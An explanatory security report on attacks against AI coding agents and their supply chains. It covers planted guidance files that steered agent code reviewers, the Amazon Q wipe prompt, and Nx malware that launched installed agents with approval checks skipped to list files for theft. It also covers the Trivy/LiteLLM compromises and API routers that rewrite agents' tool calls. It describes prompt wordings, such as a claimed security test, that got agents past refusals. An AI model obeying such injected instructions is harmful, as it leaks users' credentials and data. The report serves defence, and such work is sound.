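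On GitHub, each attack worked either in all five runs on a given model or in none. This consistency can also make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers calculate that five failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43% per run, and an attacker can keep trying.

#### Who could carry out the attack

Isbarov and colleagues argue that GitHub's usual protection, withholding secrets from forks, is weaker when an agent does the review. An agent can still follow a stranger's guidance file, because the file contains no code to block.

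It is less clear how far this applies to complete strangers. The secrets that GitHub withholds include the key the agent needs to call its model, so the researchers moved the Gemini workflow to the riskier pull_request_target event, an option that Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex reviewers on the ordinary event and don't explain how these would get a key when an outsider's fork starts them. The results apply most directly to projects that deliberately set up an agent to review outside contributions. GitHub's changes to pull_request_target in June and December 2026 should make that setup rarer, at least among projects that chose it without understanding the risk.

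### What each countermeasure stopped, and its cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine scenarios that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks to see how much each defence reduced the agents' usefulness. The table gives the number of scenarios, each of which they ran five times.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
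|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the GitHub token beside the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the three measures above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only contributions from trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine all four measures above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
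| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The one-line workflow setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents the token from being saved, and it had no downside in these tests. The researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not the project uses an agent. However, it protects only that token. The Gemini key was still exposed because the agent's own software held it.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the thefts in the test, since they relied on shell commands, but it also made the agent fail the one legitimate task that needed a shell. The restriction had no effect on the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment, which only required the agent to leave something out.

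Apart from blocking outsiders, the most effective single measure was removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md and its equivalents. This also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation, which is often written in Markdown. The protection may weaken as vendors add features. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another type of file, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could use these, but a Markdown filter would miss them. A defender would have to exclude every file that can configure the agent.

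A filter on authors blocked every attack in the set because every attack came from an outsider. The filter denies outsiders the agent's help, which is a major drawback for a project that adopted the agent to cope with outside contributions. It would not catch a malicious guidance file that a maintainer had already merged.

Taking away the agent's power to merge changes is worthwhile, even though all nine attacks still worked. The attacks aimed to produce a misleading review, leak a credential or run up a larger bill, none of which required a merge. The measure leaves the merge decision to a human, so its value depends on whether that person checks the code or trusts the review.

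Isbarov and colleagues suggest combining the first three measures for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outside work. Two attacks still worked against this combination. One inflated the bill, and the other used a false notice in the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer to approve a flaw. They did not score human approval of each run as a defence. It stops every attack if the maintainer refuses the run, but once the maintainer agrees, the agent is as exposed as before.

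The counts are useful for comparing these measures, but not for predicting success rates elsewhere, because the researchers picked nine attacks that were known to work without defences. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, so some attacks may no longer work.

### Attacks on real repositories

Evidence from real attacks is more limited and mostly concerns older flaws. The September 2026 campaign that Radware described put malicious posts in 61 repositories and used ordinary script injection. Radware found evidence that a command had run in only two cases.

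The campaign shows that attackers are willing to post in bulk to places that triage bots read, and to accept a very low success rate. Most of the posts appeared within 43 minutes, so the attacker almost certainly used automation. The campaign does not show that any agent followed a planted instruction. The posts contained commands for a shell, so the two successes don't measure how often a model would obey a message written for it. An attacker could send such messages just as easily, and they would reach every bot that reads new issues.

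The older flaws remain common. Datadog Security Labs reported in *Case for GitHub Actions security* that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. This figure isn't comparable to the 3.7% that Wang and colleagues found, because an organisation may have hundreds of workflows and is counted if just one is flawed.

An earlier campaign did include an attempt at configuration-file injection. On 1 March 2026, Openwall (2026) published a notice warning of hackerbot-claw, an automated attacker that was exploiting insecure GitHub workflows. Most of its methods were conventional. In one project, according to StepSecurity, it altered a script and used a comment to trigger a workflow that ran it. In another, it replaced the project's configuration file, CLAUDE.md, with instructions to make unauthorised changes and post false approvals.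 HEAL Security reported that Claude Code recognised the attempt and refused to follow the instructions.

That refusal is encouraging, but one refusal is weak evidence. In the GitInject tests, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored malicious guidance files in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in every run. A project's safety could therefore depend on which model its maintainers chose, perhaps only because of its price.

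## Malicious releases that gave orders to users' agents: Amazon Q and Nx

In two attacks in the summer of 2025, attackers got malicious code into official releases of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, and Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. On a user's machine, the code started an AI agent the user had already installed and gave it a task in plain English. In the Amazon Q attack, the task was to destroy the user's data; in the Nx attack, it was to find files worth stealing. Both attacks reversed the order of a triage-bot attack, which uses the agent to get at a project's releases.

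### How an outsider changed Amazon Q

Amazon Web Services (AWS) develops the Amazon Q extension for VS Code in a public GitHub repository. It built and tested the code with its own build service, CodeBuild, which held an access token for the repository. After the attack, AWS (2025) explained that an outsider could submit a pull request whose code ran during an automatic build and copied the token from the build machine's memory. Maintainers make the same mistake on GitHub when they run a fork's code under pull_request_target.

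The token also gave write access to the repository, so an attacker who stole it could change the extension's code without waiting for a maintainer to accept a pull request. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it had permissions it should not have had.

In Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Bargury used public records to reconstruct the changes. On Sunday 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 put the malicious instructions in what looked like a backup file, outside the main branch. Twenty minutes later, it changed the packaging script on the main branch to fetch that file and build it into the extension. The change took effect only in production builds, so tests would not reveal it, and the attacker copied its description from a legitimate change. AWS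 released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

It is still unclear when the attacker stole the token. The attacker claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a pull request in late June, but Bargury found no activity by that account in the repository that month. A follow-up post on Bargury's site (mbgsec, 2025) reports no deleted pull requests from June either. The attacker may have used another account. The Stack also describes how the attacker could have hidden the theft by adding malicious code to a harmless pull request and erasing it from the branch's history once the automatic build had run.

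### The order to wipe the machine

The altered extension tried to start Amazon's separate command-line agent, also called Q, with its approval requests turned off. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. If the attack had worked, it could have damaged every cloud system the developer had permission to delete.

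AWS says the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. The hacker said the error was deliberate and the release was a warning, to see whether AWS would admit to poor security. Nobody can confirm that motive, though someone who hid the change this carefully could probably have written a working version.

The cloud commentator Corey Quinn doubted that AWS could know that no customer had lost anything. The prompt told the agent to log its deletions on the user's machine, where AWS could not see them. This objection is weak if AWS has diagnosed the error correctly, because code that could not run would have deleted nothing. But The Stack reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's account. AWS's bulletins don't describe the error in enough detail to resolve the conflict. No source identifies a customer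 who lost data.

AWS has not said how many people downloaded version 1.84.0. SC Media reported more than 964,000 total installs of the extension, but that figure includes people who had stopped using it or did not update during the roughly 31 hours when 1.84.0 was the newest release. Even without the syntax error, the prompt could have done harm only on machines that also had the command-line agent.

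### What AWS changed

AWS revoked the token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0 on 19 July. It published its first bulletin on 23 July, the day 404 Media broke the story. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that AWS had failed the test if the hacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would own up.

AWS also made it harder to read CodeBuild's memory. But code running in a build can still access anything else the build can, so AWS advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. One way to prevent such builds is a filter that admits only trusted accounts.

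Such a filter has to be exact. In January 2026, AWS acknowledged in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that an outsider could pass the filters on four of its own repositories by obtaining a suitable account number. Infosecurity Magazine's *CodeBuild Flaw Put AWS Console Supply Chain At Risk* traces the error to two missing characters. One of the repositories holds the JavaScript toolkit that AWS's web console depends on.

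Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI had been "the bait" and that badly managed credentials were the real problem. The fixes support this view, since they dealt with tokens and builds. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have kept the attacker out of the repository.

### From a pull request title to the Nx publishing token

Nx had about 6 million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem, Strumpflohner traces the theft of Nx's npm publishing token to a workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow pasted each title into a shell command, which allowed ordinary script injection. No AI agent was involved at this stage.

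The workflow ran on pull_request_target, and the repository still used GitHub's old default, which gave workflow tokens write access. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones.

The Nx team added the workflow on 21 August 2025, and someone posted a warning on X that night. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon. According to Nx's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), the team did not fully understand how the flaw could expose secrets, because the workflow had no access to the npm token. The workflow remained on older branches, and GitHub used the version on the branch a pull request targeted.

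On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request, apparently against one of those branches, with commands in the title. The commands took the workflow's GitHub token and used it to start the publishing workflow with altered code. The attacker did not need to change the main branch, which protection rules would have prevented. The altered code received the npm token from the publishing workflow and sent it to an outside address. RyotaK later chained two Claude workflows in a similar way.

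The attacker began uploading malicious versions directly to npm at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported them at 8:30, but nobody on the team noticed the report until 9:58. npm removed the main packages at 10:44, about four hours after the first upload, and two smaller ones the next morning. The malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that recent Nx releases carried, but npm still let people install them, as it did with the unauthorised Cline release six months later.

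Nx then moved to trusted publishing, with a person approving each release. It also removed the flawed workflow from every branch and began requiring approval before any outsider's pull request could start a workflow.

### What the Nx package did on users' machines

An install script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens using ordinary code. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with a setting meant to skip requests for approval and asked it to write a list of file locations. The script then uploaded the listed files and the stolen credentials to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The repository names began with "s1ngularity-repository", which gave the attack its name.

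Some victims had never used Nx in their projects. Nx Console, the Nx extension for VS Code, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

On the Nx victims' machines, the agent received the attacker's instructions as its task, through the same channel as the user's own requests. A triage bot, by contrast, reads a stranger's text as material for a task it already has. Marking untrusted text as data would therefore not have helped the Nx victims. The model could refuse only if the request itself looked suspicious, and a list of file locations is a fairly ordinary request from a developer.

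### What the attackers stole

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly, including at least one GitHub token each. GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories the malware created and found that about half still worked. The total number of infected machines is unknown because the malware uploaded data only where it could create a repository.

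GitHub took the repositories down, but this did not revoke the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. GitHub eventually revoked most of them, leaving about 5% valid.

By then, attackers had used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz found more than 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 11,168 working secrets in them, far more than the original malware had collected.

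One company lost control of its AWS systems within 72 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, the malware stole a GitHub token after an employee opened a code editor with Nx Console. Intruders used the token to find the credentials of a more powerful GitHub account. They then exploited the trust between the company's GitHub workflows and AWS to obtain temporary AWS credentials, and made themselves administrators. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's code. The malware had also tried to use the employee's AI tool to search for files, but the report does not attribute any later step to that search.

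### How often the agents complied

GitGuardian found at least one AI tool on 33% of the compromised systems, while Wiz found a command-line agent on roughly half of its sample. Claude was the most common. About 15% of the victims in Wiz's sample had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q.

The malware tried to use an agent on 366 of the systems GitGuardian examined, and the agent wrote the requested file on only 95 of them, or 26%. Wiz similarly concluded that the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases.

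Refusals explain only some of the failures, though GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused. According to Wiz, Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini rejected fewer. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could use blocked almost a quarter of its runs. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit, the login didn't work, or Claude Code still required approval for the setting that skips permission checks. Often the agent complied but searched only Nx's own folder, so the attacker received 14 or 15 harmless files.

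The attacker kept rewriting the prompt during the two hours of uploads. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty identified four versions and ran them on a test Mac. The table gives his summary of how often each worked.

| What the prompt asked for | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| Text files, supposedly for an authorised security test | 50% | 100% |
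| Text and configuration files, with no reason given | 0% | 20% |
| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

McCarty ran each version only a few times, so the percentages are rough. The 20%, for example, is two runs out of ten. A successful run also did not necessarily produce anything useful to a thief. When Claude treated the request as part of a security test, it listed 181,071 files from a search that included system and application folders.

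The results show that the wording mattered a lot, and that the same wording could work on one model and fail on another. Claude accepted the security-test story every time McCarty tried it, but Wiz found that on victims' machines, mentioning penetration testing led to refusals. McCarty and Wiz may have observed different versions or settings, or the difference may be due to chance.

### What the attacker gained by using an agent

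An agent could in principle have made the malware more adaptable and harder to detect. It can interpret a loose request such as "find important configuration files" on a machine the attacker has never seen. Security software that looks for known malicious code may not flag a paragraph of English, or a file search by a program the user runs every day. Google Cloud compares this to "living off the land", in which intruders use a system's own administrative tools to avoid attention, and recommends monitoring agents as closely as those tools.

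The Nx attacker made little use of this flexibility. The wallet prompt listed folders and file-name patterns in such detail that a short conventional script could have done the same search. That script would have run on every machine, with or without an agent, and could not have refused. McCarty thinks the attacker was testing the prompts on live victims.

The agents also found little of value. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in them, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, the target of the original prompt. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in that first phase, so the agents found at most a small share of them. The GitHub tokens that gave access to the private repositories came from the malware's ordinary code.

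It is harder to judge whether the agents helped the malware avoid detection. Users noticed the Nx releases within about two hours, but nobody knows how quickly they would have noticed a version without the prompts. The low success rate is weak evidence about what a better-prepared attacker could do, because it reflects the agents of August 2025 and an attacker who had barely tested the method.

### Later malware that uses installed agents

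Attackers have since found ways to use a victim's agent for longer than a single request. Endor Labs analysed npm packages that added a malicious MCP server to coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The server used prompt injection to make the assistant read passwords and keys and send them out. In April 2026, attackers compromised the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden, and their malware wrote hidden text into developers' shell configuration files. Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) explains that coding assistants would then read this text as part of their context.

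Tenable describes malware that searches for installed coding agents and adds a hook to each one. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs automatically, so the malware starts every time the developer begins a coding session, without the model having to follow any malicious instructions.

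## From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives applications and AI agents a single interface to more than 100 language models. The attackers reached it through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build pipeline. In late February, the automated attacker hackerbot-claw had stolen a credential from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security.

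### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Between 21 and 28 February, hackerbot-claw attacked insecure GitHub workflows in projects from Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) counts five techniques and reports that the attacker ran its own code on several targets.

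The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude Opus model. InfoQ accepts this, while Datadog, one of the targets, reports it only as a claim. The claim is believable because most of the weaknesses in this campaign were well documented, and Datadog notes that current models are good at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. But an ordinary script could probably have done much of the same work, and the later attacks don't depend on whether an agent or a script ran the account.

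hackerbot-claw's attempt to steer a Claude reviewer through a CLAUDE.md file failed, but the theft at Trivy required no help from a model. A misconfigured workflow exposed a personal access token, a GitHub credential that carries permissions from the account that created it. According to HEAL Security, the attacker used it to rename Trivy's repository, delete every GitHub release between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1, and push a suspicious file to Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX. Aqua restored the repository and released version 0.69.2.

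### The incomplete rotation at Aqua Security

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, replacing them and revoking the old ones. On 19 March, attackers used Aqua credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua Security (2026) found that the rotation had missed some credentials and that the attacker had kept access through them. Microsoft (2026) likewise traced the March attack to an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up.

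It is less certain how the attacker kept that access. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), Aqua took a few days to rotate its credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once. The entry raises the possibility that an attacker with a token that still worked copied the new secrets during that time, as Aqua created them. Cline's staff had made a simpler mistake the month before by deleting the wrong npm token.

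It is also unclear who was behind the first theft. Security companies attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, which Trend Micro describes as a criminal group. GitGuardian (2026) puts hackerbot-claw's theft, the incomplete credential rotation and the March attack in one timeline, but the timeline shows only that the access continued. TeamPCP may have run the bot itself or obtained the credentials from whoever did.

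### How old version numbers delivered new code

Git, the system that records a project's history, lets maintainers attach a tag, such as a version number, to a commit. Someone with enough access to the repository can later move the tag to a different commit. Workflows commonly refer to an action by its tag, such as v1 for Claude Code Action, and the runner downloads whatever code the tag points to when the workflow runs.

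According to Mondoo, the attackers redirected version tags to malicious code in two components: 76 of the 77 tags in trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, and all 7 in the related setup-trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) gives 75 of 76 for trivy-action. The attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

A maintainer who had chosen an old version of trivy-action and never updated it would still have run the attackers' code at the next scan. The project's workflow file would not have changed, so there was nothing to review. Pinning the action to a commit hash would have protected against the moved tags.

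GitGuardian examined a sample of 30,353 repositories and found 474, or 1.6%, that had run the malicious code on 19 or 20 March, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026). The 474 included repositories from Canonical, Microsoft and NASA.

On 23 March, attackers used the same method on a second scanner, Checkmarx's KICS. Future AGI reports that they took over a service account and moved all 35 tags of the KICS action. In July the FBI linked the attacks on Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM to TeamPCP, according to Qualysec (2026).

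### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

LiteLLM built its releases on CircleCI, a commercial build service. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained how a scan there exposed the token. The developers had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline picked up a compromised version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container image registries. The scan did not need these credentials, but the compromised scanner could read them.

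Changing any one of these arrangements would probably have protected the token. For example, if the scan had run in its own environment, the compromised scanner could have stolen only what was in that environment.

TeamPCP does not seem to have chosen LiteLLM in advance. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* cites the threat intelligence company CloudSEK, which says the group never targeted LiteLLM directly. The attackers had put credential-stealing code into a tool that many projects ran, and one of them happened to hold a token for a very popular package.

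Early explanations of the theft differed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported a suspected takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account, while NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) pointed to a core maintainer's GitHub account. OSV's Python advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) attributed the releases to an API token exposed through Trivy, as did Dholakia and Jaff's later account.

The attackers may also have controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. On the day of the attack, that account closed the public report of the malware as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) cites this as a sign that the maintainer had been "very likely fully compromised".

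The token let the attackers upload packages straight to PyPI, as others had done on npm with the tokens stolen from Nx and Cline. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository, so a user who checked the source on GitHub before installing would have seen nothing wrong.

### What versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did

Both versions searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch found that the malware also spread through Kubernetes clusters.

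HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so a developer could trigger the theft by running an unrelated Python program on a machine with that version installed.

The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware started a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and started another process, until the machine ran out of memory. A user named McMahon traced his machine's crash to LiteLLM and published the findings on FutureSearch's site. Snyk considers the crash an unintended side effect. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, which lacked the startup file, they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

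None of this needed prompt injection. From the theft at Aqua to the uploads on PyPI, no model had to follow a planted instruction.

### How long the packages were available

Dholakia and Jaff write that version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that the two packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, a step that stops new installations. Future AGI's more detailed timeline puts the upload of 1.82.8 at 10:52 and the quarantine at about 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload. Xcitium's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breach* (2026) instead says the releases stayed up for roughly three hours.

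The shorter figure is more reliable because it comes from the maintainers and fits the detailed timeline. Some of the confusion may come from LiteLLM's advice that anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC should check their systems. That period is a cautious range for an investigation. It runs until LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages, and is much longer than the time the packages were available.

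People could download the malware from PyPI for forty minutes, but a container image built with it would still contain it afterwards, and stolen keys work until someone revokes them.

### Why a model gateway is worth attacking

Some organisations use LiteLLM as a library inside their programs. Others run it as a gateway, a central API router through which all their applications and agents reach models. The gateway needs the keys for every provider it connects to, so NetSPI argues that compromising it exposes an organisation's access to all of its model providers at once. Users' API keys also pass through the gateway, and LiteLLM (2026) admitted that an unrelated bug from the same month could copy them into the software's own logs in some configurations. An attacker who controls a gateway could also rewrite the models' responses, but nobody has reported that these two releases did so.

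However, many gateways escaped the March attack. LiteLLM says its official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. People who installed the library from PyPI without pinning a version were most at risk, and some of them did not know they were installing it.

LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of other software, such as an agent framework or an MCP server. GitGuardian found 1,705 PyPI packages that could have installed a malicious version. One of them was DSPy, a framework for building programs on language models, which has 5 million downloads a month. Google's library for its cloud AI services, which has 181 million monthly downloads, could also install LiteLLM as an optional extra.

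LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the attack, according to NetSPI. That is an average of nearly 90,000 every 40 minutes. The number of malicious downloads was probably lower, because many projects request a particular older version.

### CloudSEK's estimate of exposed organisations

On 12 August, CloudSEK (2026) announced that it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that the LiteLLM incident might have affected, and it has published a searchable list. StepSecurity counted 2,186 organisations and 78,330 distinct secrets in CloudSEK's data, which is probably why The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) has a lower number in its headline than in its text.

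CloudSEK built its list of organisations from about 434,000 files that it obtained from confidential sources. It judged that the attackers had captured these files during the campaign. For each organisation, the list gives a name, a domain, the number of secrets exposed, the number of runs, and a confidence label of high or medium. Outsiders can't fully check how CloudSEK obtained the files or matched them to organisations.

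The Hacker News stresses that the total is "not a victim count". A file containing a company's key shows that the key probably leaked, but not that anyone used it. Corgea (2026) similarly describes the figures as a reconstruction of who was exposed.

Headlines that attribute the exposure of all 2,500 organisations to LiteLLM are probably wrong. According to StepSecurity, the data covers 19 to 24 March, and the malicious LiteLLM releases did not exist until 24 March. The earlier data must have come from elsewhere in the campaign, most likely from pipelines that ran the altered Trivy or KICS components.

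CloudSEK's other figure, 434,000 affected software pipelines, looks like a count of files. The security company Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen material containing 433,909 files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Of these, 118,829 held data copied from runners and were tied to 2,488 business domains. One pipeline can run many times and produce a new file each time, so the number of distinct pipelines must be much smaller than 434,000.

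Hudson Rock's count of domains gives some support to CloudSEK's estimate of organisations. But the two companies appear to have analysed much the same stolen material, so both figures could contain the same errors.

TechRadar reported that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft. StepSecurity says most of the organisations did not know their build systems had leaked credentials until CloudSEK published the list, which would explain why nobody had revoked them.

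### The second LiteLLM compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated testing, scanning and publishing into isolated environments, began moving to trusted publishing, and started signing its container images so users could verify where the images came from. But on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

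The cause was another credential that nobody had revoked. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM's Jensen and Wang (2026), traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but the master key stayed active.

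The platform's agents wrote code and opened pull requests, so they needed access to GitHub. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation, which allowed far more access than the agents needed. On 10 October an attacker used the old master key to enter the platform and take that token. GitHub did not require a second login factor, because the owner had already passed that check when creating the token.

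The attacker then ran workflows on internal branches to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. A proposed change to the release repository was not approved, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the repository's restrictions and pushed the change directly. The change made the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository.

As a further safeguard, LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, to publish fixes faster, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

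The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it by 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the container images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to that registry. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Like the count for Cline, this doesn't show how many machines ran the package. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz said this matched a known scheme in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

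The checks LiteLLM added after March would not have caught the malicious October release. In March, the attackers bypassed the official pipeline, so a missing signature could have warned users. In October, the official pipeline built the malicious version and gave it a genuine signature. LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key in November, so intruders have one less secret to steal, but an intruder who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign malicious releases.

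## API routers that rewrite an agent's commands

An attacker can intercept traffic between agents and their models by breaking into a gateway like LiteLLM, or simply by running an API router for customers to use. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers and found nine that put malicious code into the commands agents received.

### Where a router sits

People use routers because one account gives access to many companies' models, and the router can switch to another provider when the first one fails. Some resellers also charge less than the provider, or sell access in regions the provider doesn't serve. The developer usually has to change only one setting, the web address where the agent sends its requests. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, looked at 25 popular agents and chat programs for which such a setting makes sense,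 and found that 23 accept the user's own key or a custom address.

TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts the agent's connection to a router, but it protects data only between the two ends of that connection. Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. In between, it holds the whole exchange in readable form, including the developer's files and any passwords in them. The router's operator doesn't have to break the encryption or forge a certificate, as an eavesdropper on the network would, because the developer has set the agent to send everything to the router.

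Routers also buy access from each other. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

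### One changed package name

Suppose someone sets up a harmless test with two empty packages on a public registry, demo-charts and demo-chart. A developer asks an agent to draw a chart, and the model decides the project needs demo-charts. It returns a sentence saying so and a tool call containing the install command. The router deletes the final "s" from the package name in the command and changes nothing else. The agent receives a correctly formed request to install demo-chart and installs it from the usual registry. The output goes back through the router, which can restore the missing letter before the model reads it.

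The provider's records now show demo-charts and the developer's machine has demo-chart, but nobody compares the two. In a real attack, demo-chart would belong to the attacker, and its install script could steal credentials, as the Nx attack's script did. The package would also stay on the machine after the developer stopped using the router.

An agent connected directly to a provider can reasonably treat a tool call as coming from the model. Luo and colleagues point out that agents do the same when there is a router in between, even though they cannot verify where the call came from. The provider attaches nothing to the call that would reveal a change, and the agent runs any correctly formatted call.

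Liu and colleagues confirmed this with their own test router, sending 1,000 requests per type of attack through it from each of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The altered tool calls arrived in a valid format in at least 99.6% of cases. This figure measures only whether the calls arrived, and a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped some of them.

### What 428 routers did

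Liu and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest but the router is not. They divide the router's attacks into two classes. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call. In secret exfiltration, it copies passwords and keys from the traffic without changing anything, so the user has nothing to notice. They also describe two refinements of payload injection. In dependency-targeted injection, the router changes a package name, which gets past a filter that checks only which sites a command contacts. In conditional delivery, it tampers only when a chosen condition is met.

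The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. For each router, they opened an account and connected a coding agent in an isolated environment. They gave the agent tasks that normally involve shell commands, package installations and file changes, ran every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also let canary credentials pass through the routers. A canary credential is a working key that its owner monitors but never uses, so any activity means someone has taken it.

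One paid router and eight free ones replaced a command or a dependency with one that an attacker controlled. Someone else used the researchers' Amazon cloud keys after they passed through 17 of the free routers. One free router drained a cryptocurrency wallet after the wallet's private key passed through it, costing the researchers less than $50.

About 2% of the routers carried out injection, and 4% of the free ones stole cloud keys. Paying for access did not guarantee honest service, but one case among 28 paid routers is too few to show whether they are safer. The true number of thefts may be higher, because a thief can copy a key and use it later or never. The figures mostly describe routers from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the routers that large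 companies run for their own staff.

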